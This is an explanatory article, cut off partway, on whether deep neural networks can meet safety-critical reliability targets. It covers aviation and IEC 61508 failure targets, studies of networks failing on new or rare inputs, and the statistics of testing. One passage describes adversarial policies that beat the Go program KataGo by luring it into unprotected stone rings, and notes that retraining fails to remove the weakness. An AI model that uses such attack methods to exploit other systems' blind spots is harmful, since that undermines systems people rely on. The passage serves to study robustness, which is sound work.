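# Is deep learning reliable enough for safety-critical use within its operating limits?

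## What do "safety-critical", "reliable" and "within operating limits" mean?

Deep learning builds software from examples. A computer adjusts the internal numbers of a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its outputs match what people want. Neural networks detect pedestrians for driverless cars and mark suspicious spots on medical scans, and manufacturers are preparing them for aircraft. A wrong output in any of these uses can kill someone. Engineers call a function safety-critical when its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage.

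Arguments about whether such networks are reliable enough often depend on what people count. A detector that gets 99.9% of its images right seems excellent, but it can still make an alarming number of errors per hour if it processes many images. This section therefore starts by defining the terms and units.

### How a network gets its behaviour

A network that finds pedestrians in camera images, for example, consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. The network receives an image as a grid of pixel values, and its last layer outputs boxes with scores, such as 0.97 for "pedestrian here".

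At first the weights are random, so the boxes the network draws are meaningless. Developers then run the network on many images in which people have marked the pedestrians. For each batch of images, a program computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs are from the marks. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes and moves to the next batch. When the loss stops falling, developers check the network on images they kept out of training. For safety-critical use, they normally freeze the weights at this point, so the same image keeps producing the same output.

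In that respect a frozen network is like any other program, but its behaviour comes about differently. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that programmers traditionally write a system's rules as code, whereas training infers them from data. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and probably nobody could, since it would have to cover people on crutches and people carrying mattresses. The network learns from the marked images instead. A specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process too, and a network can perform "as it was trained to but not as we intended" even when no part is broken and the code has no errors.

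Inspecting the trained network doesn't help much either. Modern networks may have hundreds of millions of weights, and Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Safely Entering the Deep* that source code review, a core practice in the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, does not apply to them.

### Failure as a matter of chance

A fixed calculation can have a probability of failure because the inputs it receives vary randomly. John Rushby explains in *What Is S/W Assurance?* that a software bug causes a failure every time the right circumstances arise, but those circumstances arise at random. For a car's camera, they include who steps into the street, what they are wearing and how the scene is lit. Engineers call the frequency of each kind of input in actual use the operational profile, and any reliability figure applies to one such profile. The same detector can have one failure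 rate in a quiet suburb and another outside a stadium on match day.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job without failure for a stated time in stated conditions. The definition Borg and colleagues use adds a desired level of confidence, because ten trials, for example, are too few to establish a reliability of 0.999.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour or per mile of operation. If the rate is a constant λ per hour, the reliability over t hours is e^(−λt). For example, a system that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a probability of about 0.999 of running for ten hours without failure.

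Some systems, such as airbags, act only when called on. Their reliability is usually measured by the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on a request chosen at random from actual use. Multiplying this probability by the number of requests per hour gives a failure rate. If a car needs emergency braking once in 10,000 hours and the braking fails on one request in 1,000, the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

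We also need to define failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner makers, counts both the loss of a function and its malfunction as failures. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, adds unintended function, and says that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss. For example, if a car's pedestrian detector stops producing output, the rest of the car can detect this and stop, but if the detector reports an empty road when a person is there, its output looks normal.

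### What lies within the limits

All these measures hold only under stated conditions. For an automated car, these are set out in its operational design domain (ODD), which lists the road types, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. An ODD might cover city streets with speed limits up to 60 km/h, by day or night, without snow. Airliners have a rough counterpart. Their makers must show that equipment works throughout the normal operating envelope in the flight manual, and in outside conditions the airplane can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence and lightning.

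Two of the FAA's rules for calculating risk also work well for cars. For an airplane designed to land in very poor visibility, the safety analysis should usually treat such weather as certain instead of multiplying the risk by the small chance of fog. If a failure can occur only in one phase of flight, the target applies to the risk in that phase, not to the average over the whole flight. Similarly, a car whose ODD includes rain at night has to be reliable in rain at night, however many miles it drives in sunshine.

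An ODD is also a coarse description. It specifies conditions such as road type and weather, while a network's output depends on pixels. A network can therefore be within its operating limits and still receive inputs unlike its training data. For example, a man in a dinosaur costume crossing a dry street at noon is well inside the ODD of most driverless taxis, but he may resemble nothing in the training images.

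### Reliable, safe and robust

An IEEE overview of the field distinguishes reliability, which concerns whether a system performs its intended function, from safety, which concerns whether it causes harm. A car that always braked as specified would be reliable, but it would be dangerous if the specification covered only people on marked crossings. A driverless taxi that pulled over and ended its trip at every puff of steam would be unreliable but fairly safe, apart from some risk to the traffic behind.

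Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* is the best-known statement of this view. Leveson writes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because safety is a property of the whole system, not of any one component. In *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, a reliability engineer with more than thirty years' experience quotes Leveson and accepts that each can exist without the other, but insists that the two still tend to go together.

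How closely safety and reliability are linked depends on whether the system has somewhere safe to stop. A taxi can usually pull over if something fails. Losing a vital function on an airliner at 10,000 metres is itself dangerous because the aircraft has nowhere to stop, so reliability makes up much of its safety.

A third property, robustness, means in machine learning that small or irrelevant changes to an input do not change the output. Older engineering usage is broader, and the definition in Borg and colleagues covers correct function despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A network that reported "no pedestrian" for every image would be perfectly robust in the machine learning sense, but useless because it would miss every pedestrian. If a network changes its answer under a contrived pattern of pixels that never occurs on a road, it is less robust, but its failure rate in ordinary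 use is no higher.

### The numbers that engineers aim for

In aviation the permitted frequency of a failure depends on how bad its effects would be. The FAA gives these upper bounds for airliners, as average probabilities per flight hour:

| Severity | Effects | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ |
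| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In the 1960s, the British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes combined. Checking every hazard against one shared limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and allotted each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

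Rushby reports another way to derive the same number. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and none of these failures should occur in the life of the type, each kind of failure is allowed a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Successful types today have thousands of aircraft, which fly more and last longer, but the target has not changed. On the same assumptions, a fleet of 5,000 whose systems only just met the target would suffer around fifty catastrophic failures. The target is best understood as a convention with reasonable origins. It remains in force, and according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

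The FAA treats the figures as aids to judgement. Meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The FAA also requires that no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, normally even if its calculated probability is low.

Outside aviation, the common reference is IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems from which several industries have derived their own. A third edition was in draft in 2025. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Safety integrity is close to reliability as defined above: Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, give it as the probability that a safety system performs its specified function under all the stated conditions within a stated time. The tables that Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* reproduces set one range for functions that act on occasional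 demand and another for those that work continuously:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The strictest level stops about where aviation's catastrophic category begins.

The IEC, which publishes the standard, sets these targets "for a safety function", such as stopping a press when a hand enters it. Analysts can estimate how much hardware contributes to failures, because parts wear out at rates that statistics describe well. The ILO Encyclopaedia separates these random hardware failures from systematic faults, which are errors in specification or design that cause trouble under particular combinations of inputs. Software has only systematic faults. According to *Software SILs*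 in the SCSC Newsletter, the British safety regulator introduced the idea of an integrity level because engineers thought that nobody could treat such faults probabilistically.

In practice, therefore, engineers usually judge software by how it was developed. The equipment maker Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* explains that "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software developed using the techniques listed in the standard as appropriate for a SIL 3 function. Nobody has measured its failure rate at 10⁻⁸ per hour. A contributor to the engineers' mailing-list thread *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (2024) noted that ISO 26262 likewise requires failure rates for hardware but not for software.

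Aviation similarly applies stricter development rules to more dangerous functions, but how those rules relate to failure rates has never been settled. In *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), EASA held that for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. Airbus and others objected to making that a formal safety objective, and EASA withdrew the wording. Rushby calls the problem a conundrum because it is not obvious why more evidence that software is correct should count as evidence that it fails less often.

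Neural networks fit this scheme badly. They are software and do not wear out, but the established development rules assume written requirements and readable code. Unlike ordinary software, a network usually comes with an error rate on test data. Comparing that rate with the tables above requires some care.

### From errors per frame to failures per hour

Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 10 camera frames a second and is wrong on 0.1% of them. It processes 36,000 frames an hour, so it makes 36 errors an hour. Compared directly with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that rate is 36 billion times too high.

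But these 36 errors would not cause 36 accidents. Many are harmless because they concern a person on the far pavement or a box that is slightly too small. Many others last for only one frame. The next image arrives a tenth of a second later, when a car at 50 km/h has moved 1.4 metres, and driving software commonly tracks objects across several frames, so one gap changes nothing. An error leads to an accident only if it concerns someone in the car's path, lasts long enough to delay braking, and no other part of the system compensates for it. The targets apply to this whole sequence of events, while the 0.1% covers only the initial error.

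(A network that reads X-rays gets no second frame. Each scan is one demand, so unless a doctor also looks at the image, an error rate per scan is already close to a probability of failure on demand.)

For the car, then, safety depends mostly on how the errors are spread over time. At the same error rate per frame, the 36 wrong frames might be 36 separate errors of a tenth of a second each, or a single run of 3.6 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 50 metres.

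Errors in successive frames are far from independent. The same person in the same coat stands against the same wall, the pixels barely change, and whatever caused the first miss is still there a tenth of a second later. If errors were independent, long runs of them would practically never happen. With an error rate of 0.001 per frame, the chance that three given successive frames are all wrong would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, and the chance for thirty would be 10⁻⁹⁰.

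If the overall error rate stays at 0.1% but each wrong frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, errors come in runs that average ten frames, at 3.6 runs an hour. About one run in twenty lasts three seconds or more, so a run that long happens about once every six hours.

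## Why do networks fail on inputs they were designed to handle?

A detector can miss a pedestrian for three seconds in an ordinary scene that is within its operational design domain (ODD) and easy for people, even if it scored well on similar test images. Experiments have found several causes, and bigger networks and more data help with some more than others.

### Fresh images from the same source

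Developers assume that a network will do about as well on new images as it did on test images of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested that assumption on two labelled image benchmarks that had been in use for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand. The team collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and repeating the original procedure for choosing and labelling images. For ImageNet, the source was photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years. They ran image classifiers published over a decade on the new images.

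All the networks did worse on the new test sets than on the old ones. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain about one point of the drop. Years of keeping the designs that scored well on the old test images don't seem to explain the rest, because that should have made the newest and most heavily tuned networks lose the most, and they tended to lose the least. The ranking of the networks also hardly changed.

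That left a slight difference in difficulty. Several workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed a given class, so the team knew what share had picked each one. The team built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels. Compared with the original test set, the networks scored about 2 points better on the photographs that workers had picked most often, and almost 12 points worse on photographs with roughly the original pick rate. So accuracy moved by about 14 points because of a property that nobody would think to write into an ODD. A small trial on CIFAR-10 suggested that the images hardest for the networks were no harder for people.

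Better networks lose fewer percentage points of accuracy on fresh images, which is encouraging, but safety engineers count failures. At least on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the better the network was, the larger the factor by which its error rate on fresh images exceeded its error rate on the test set. The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8. A much weaker method without deep learning lost 12.5 points, but its error rate less than doubled. On ImageNet, the error rate grew by a factor of 1.6 for the best network and 1.3 for AlexNet, one of the oldest networks in the comparison.

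The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concluded that machine-learning components cannot be guaranteed to perform consistently across all their operating conditions.

### One recipe, fifty different networks

A number called the random seed determines the weights a network has before training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The fifty networks differed little on the usual test, with accuracy of about 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

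Yet any two copies gave different answers on about 16% of the standard test images. They were equally accurate, but often made mistakes on different images. The differences grew on images altered to mimic the effects of bad weather or a poor camera. Under heavy pixelation, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the spread between copies grew more than twentyfold, to 2.4 percentage points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the degraded ones.

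D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many different networks can reach high test accuracy while relying on different features of the image, and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. Misleading training data can't be the whole explanation, because then all fifty copies should have failed in the same way.

The team found the same thing in a network that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Two copies of the network behaved almost identically on images from the four camera types in the training data, but differed noticeably on images from a fifth type. A clinic with the fifth type of camera would still be using the network for its stated purpose.

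In the same study, a larger network pre-trained on some 300 million images was more accurate, but its copies were still not interchangeable. Under heavy pixelation it averaged 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network, and the spread between copies shrank to 0.8 points. On images with very low contrast, average accuracy rose from 9% to 46%, but the spread grew from 0.8 to 1.9 points. On the standard images, pairs of copies disagreed 6.4% of the time, compared with 16% for the smaller network. That comparison somewhat favors the larger network, because its thirty copies shared their pre-training and differed only in the last stage.

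The National Academies committee says researchers still need to develop practical ways to prevent, or at least detect, this kind of accidental reliance on the wrong features. Until they do, a test result applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If a developer retrains the network, even on the same data, the new version may have the same score but different weaknesses.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

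A network can do well on a task overall but badly on the part that matters most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in an existing network for reading chest X-rays, built on a public collection of 112,120 images and designed to detect collapsed lungs, among other tasks. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked which cases of collapsed lung in the test set had a drain.

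The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. The overall AUC was 0.87, which matched the published result, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Cases with a drain dominated the overall figure because they made up 80% of the total. The network had apparently learned, at least in part, to look for the drain. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the network did worse on the group that includes untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

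The same problem can arise without any misleading clue. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test set, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. Subtle fractures were therefore 6% of the total but about a third of the misses (four of twelve). Four misses is a small number, but the difference was statistically significant.

Researchers have since developed training methods that minimise the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. These methods work if each image's group is known. *Beyond Metadata*, a July 2026 paper on medical imaging, reports that the necessary records are often incomplete or missing, and proposes a way to recover the groups without them. A hospital can check for chest drains if it knows they matter, but it will miss factors that nobody has thought to check. Auditors also normally divide the test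 data by attributes in the patient's record, while *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes failures that depend on properties of the image signal that no record contains.

Software can search automatically for subgroups on which a network performs badly by grouping images that look similar to the network. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed-lung images. It separated a cluster with few errors, in which 84% of patients had drains, from one with many errors, in which 17% did. It found little on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. The 2026 chest X-ray paper gives a reason to expect such results. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, so the property behind a failure may leave little trace in the network's internal signals. A larger network doesn't obviously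 solve this, because the problem is a lack of information about which subgroups exist.

### Situations that almost never occur

Some conditions are inside the operational design domain (ODD) but rarely appear in the training data. Training lowers the average loss over all images. If a situation makes up one image in 10,000 and the network gets every one of them wrong, its accuracy falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so training does very little to correct those errors.

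Rare situations matter more because there are so many kinds of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each occurs on average once every ten million miles. A car would then meet one of them about every thousand miles. Ten million miles of recordings would contain, on average, only one example of each kind, and no examples of more than a third of the kinds. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the safety problem in automated driving stems from this combination of rare dangerous events and scenes that can vary in a huge number of ways. The paper extends the argument to aerospace and the diagnosis of rare diseases.

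*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a public collection of difficult driving scenes from the driverless-taxi company Waymo and reports how rare they were in the company's recordings. An automatic search kept 6,888 of nearly seven million miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed those miles and rejected about 70% of them, leaving some 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

To remedy this, several groups now collect such scenes on purpose, but the collections are small. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces the KITScenes LongTail dataset, which has a thousand scenes of nine seconds each, or two and a half hours of driving, half of it for training. The dataset includes accidents and road closures, but also night driving and overtaking, because these are uncommon in the recordings. An ODD that reads "by day or night" treats the two equally, but the training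 data may contain less night driving. The paper also reports that newer driving models, which write out their reasoning before they steer, do not yet steer in line with that reasoning, so general knowledge may not make up for missing examples.

Automatic emergency braking has improved, but unevenly. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tests it with a pedestrian dummy. According to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% of them in 2025. The testers also dressed the dummy in the high-visibility clothing that road workers wear. This did not worsen the results by day, but at night some cars did better and others failed to detect the dummy at all. AAA tested whole cars, so the fault may not lie in a neural network, but a road worker in reflective clothing is an ordinary thing to encounter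 at night.

### Gaps in very strong systems

These failures may mean only that networks aren't good enough yet, and that the gaps will close as average skill rises. The board game Go provides a test of this idea because Go programs have been far better than any human for years. The strongest public one, KataGo, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could test positions on KataGo's network but could not see its weights, and in games it could only make legal moves. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of its games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman, yet amateurs can beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large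 ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect before the attacker captures the whole ring in one move. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several of the top programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that the improved program never lost to the original attacker. After a little more training, the attacker found a slight variation and won 92% of its games. The team then ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn against each other. A new attacker, using less than 5% as much computation as the final defender, beat it in 81% of games, although defenders that searched deeply had become harder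 to beat. Finally, the team replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a newer design, and ring attacks worked on that too. The networks had evidently learned about particular rings rather than rings in general, since they kept losing to variations that look much the same to a human and that a beginner can learn to handle.

The Go results are weak evidence of how often a driverless car will fail. KataGo almost never falls into the trap against normal opponents, and nobody on an ordinary street spends weeks of computing time looking for a car's weak spots. But the results do undermine the common inferences that a system with excellent average performance has no serious gaps, and that adding examples of a failure to the training data removes the whole family of failures. The second inference matters more for cars and scanners, because developers usually deal with a failure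 by adding examples of it.

### The case against safety-critical use

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre and has advised the US road-safety regulator, draws a general conclusion from such failures in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). She starts from a distinction in cognitive science between bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from the senses, and top-down reasoning, which uses experience and expectation to fill in what is missing. Top-down reasoning lets a driver recognise and stop at a stop sign half hidden by a branch.

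She argues that machine learning does only the bottom-up half, which is enough to keep a car in its lane on a sunny, well-marked road. But driving and medicine regularly involve incomplete and contradictory information, and collecting more examples fills the gaps one at a time, with no foreseeable end. She concludes that such systems should not operate in safety-critical roles "without significant human oversight".

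Cummings has held to this position, recommending in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (2025) that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, be used "Never in safety-critical systems". In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she describes track tests in which cars in hands-free mode drove towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles per hour. She reports that after a couple of hundred runs, one driver-assist system now on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian, even though a person in the road ahead is a very ordinary input in driving.

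Her evidence is stronger than her theory. In 2021 she wrote that a traffic sign partly hidden by leaves was impossible for a vision algorithm to interpret. But larger networks keep much more of their accuracy on degraded images, and night-time braking has improved a great deal since 2019, which suggests that the limitation is a matter of degree. This improvement would be hard to explain if networks completely lacked a faculty that these tasks supposedly need. However, KataGo looks many moves ahead and still kept its blind spot, so adding a form of reasoning does not guarantee a fix. Her argument holds up better as the claim that these systems still fail too often, and too unpredictably, on inputs they should handle.

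The National Academies committee contrasts the best accuracy on ImageNet, 97.0%, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and says that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is rough. The 97% comes from a 2019 paper and is in line with scores that allow a network five guesses per image. It is also a rate per image, while aviation states its 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Still, changing the units would not by itself remove a difference of seven orders of magnitude. The committee's conclusion is milder than Cummings's. It says engineers should design whole systems that reach the target even though the network in them can't, for instance by adding radar and other sensors.

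### People and ordinary software fail too

The usual reply is that human operators and conventional programs also fail in the conditions they are meant for, so the same failures cannot disqualify networks. Cummings herself provides some of the best evidence for this. She flew F-18s when computers first took over the control surfaces of fighter aircraft, and she told Physics Today that in those three years an average of one person a month died, always because of problems between pilot and machine. Her 2021 article also discusses the 737 MAX, for which Boeing put immature control software with no neural network into a type of aircraft that had been flying for over fifty years.

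Her team measured drivers' brain activity during four hours in a simulator and found that it dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though the drivers were steering the whole time. This casts doubt on the remedy she proposes. If attention fades that quickly in someone who is driving, a person who only watches a machine drive may not be a reliable safeguard. She accepts that such cars will need some way to check whether the driver could take over.

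She has an answer to the comparison with humans. Supporters of driverless cars often cite a figure from the US regulator that drivers cause 94% of crashes. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, she notes that the regulator described the driver's error as the last event in a chain, not as the cause of the crash. She argues that removing the driver moves human error from the road into the code. Both points are fair, but neither shows that errors in the code do more harm than the ones they replace. She also opposes a ban on driverless cars and doesn't ask for perfection, because she thinks demanding it could deprive society of the technology's benefits. The disagreement is therefore about how often each kind of driver or doctor fails, and how sure anyone needs to be before relying on the machine.

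The reply works only if the comparison looks beyond average error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that medical experts put great effort into learning to recognise the rare, dangerous and subtle forms of a disease, while a network's training gives these forms little weight. A radiologist and a network with the same overall error rate may therefore do very different amounts of harm. Cars that run the same network also share its errors. Ten thousand of them will all tend to miss the same kind of pedestrian until someone notices and retrains the network, whereas that many human drivers would rarely look away at the same moment.

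## How much testing would prove a network reliable enough?

The obvious way to learn how often a network fails is to run it in its intended conditions and count the failures. When failures are very rare, this takes an enormous amount of testing, as it would for any system.

### The 3/λ rule

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and its manufacturer wants to show that this rate is below λ per hour. The manufacturer runs the system for t hours and sees no failures. If the true rate were λ, the chance of this happening would be e^(−λt), and at higher rates it would be smaller. By convention, engineers claim 95% confidence if a system with a failure rate of λ or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λt = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the system must run for about 3/λ hours without a failure, or about 4.6/λ hours for 99%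 confidence.

The rule also works for systems that act on demand. About 3/p requests without a failure support the claim that the probability of failure on demand is below p.

| Limit to show, per hour | Failure-free hours | One system running nonstop | A thousand systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
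| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is aviation's limit for catastrophic failures.

Many good systems would fail such a test. A system with half the permitted failure rate would average 1.5 failures during the test, so it has only a 22% chance of finishing without any. A system has a 90% chance only if its true failure rate is nearly thirty times lower than the limit.

### How many miles would a car have to drive?

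In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

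Each death during the test raises the total mileage needed to support the same claim. After one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 and the cars would need about 435 million miles. After two, it becomes 6.3 and they would need about 580 million.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that they are 20% better than human drivers:

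| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate close to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing an improvement takes so long because the two death counts have to differ by more than chance would explain. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and cars that are 20% safer about 99. With smaller counts, a gap of that proportion could easily arise by chance. Even at 11 billion miles, the test would miss a real 20% improvement one time in five. For a 5% improvement, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

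These figures are optimistic in one respect, because they depend on the human death rate being fixed and exactly known. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because cars improved. It also includes motorcyclists, who die about twenty times as often per mile. Comparing the network with car drivers alone would lower the benchmark and require more test miles.

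A hundred cars is a small fleet, though. Three thousand would cover 275 million miles in five months, and a commercial service such as Waymo's can drive the distances needed to test injury and crash rates. But those cars carry passengers while the evidence is being collected, and a low injury rate doesn't establish a low death rate, because the failures that kill people may differ from those that only injure them.

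### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

This problem arose decades ago with ordinary aviation software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered several ways for NASA to avoid such long testing. None worked for software with a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they called ultra-reliable.

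One idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug appears more rarely than the one before. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data showing a similar pattern in some large real systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

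Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But someone has to show that they fail independently. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than expected, a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

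Testing faster than real time helps only with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system makes one decision a day and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it is ultra-reliable. Flight controls and the camera systems of driverless cars process ten or more inputs a second. Testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

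Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' rule weights each possible rate λ by e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have produced the clean record. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over these weights gives

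P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of a thousand more, but only about one chance in a thousand of a million more. For even odds of a billion hours, the observer needs a billion clean hours first. (On the same assumption, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which agrees with the rule above.)

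An observer with good reasons to trust the system in advance can start from a stronger belief, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants a 50% chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only a thousand, must more or less believe this from the start. They also doubted that a developer's good record could justify such a belief. Even if ten projects out of ten have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is only 11/12, assuming we knew nothing beforehand.

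Ultra-reliable systems can exist. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew this only because very many switches had been in service for a long time. It is difficult to establish such reliability before a system enters service, and regulators have sometimes approved systems without that evidence. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

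Engineers still disagree about what follows from the 1993 argument. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe colleagues who reject probabilities for design faults altogether, and others who cite the argument to defend certifying software by how it was developed. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither position. They consider it useful to know when a calculation shows that we have little ground for confidence in a system.

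### What a clean record assumes

The 3/λ rule depends on four assumptions, and neural networks put pressure on all of them.

The tests have to match the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Networks seem especially sensitive to such changes. The best CIFAR-10 network's error rate nearly tripled on fresh images that Recht and colleagues collected, so a test that looks representative could understate the failure rate by a similar factor.

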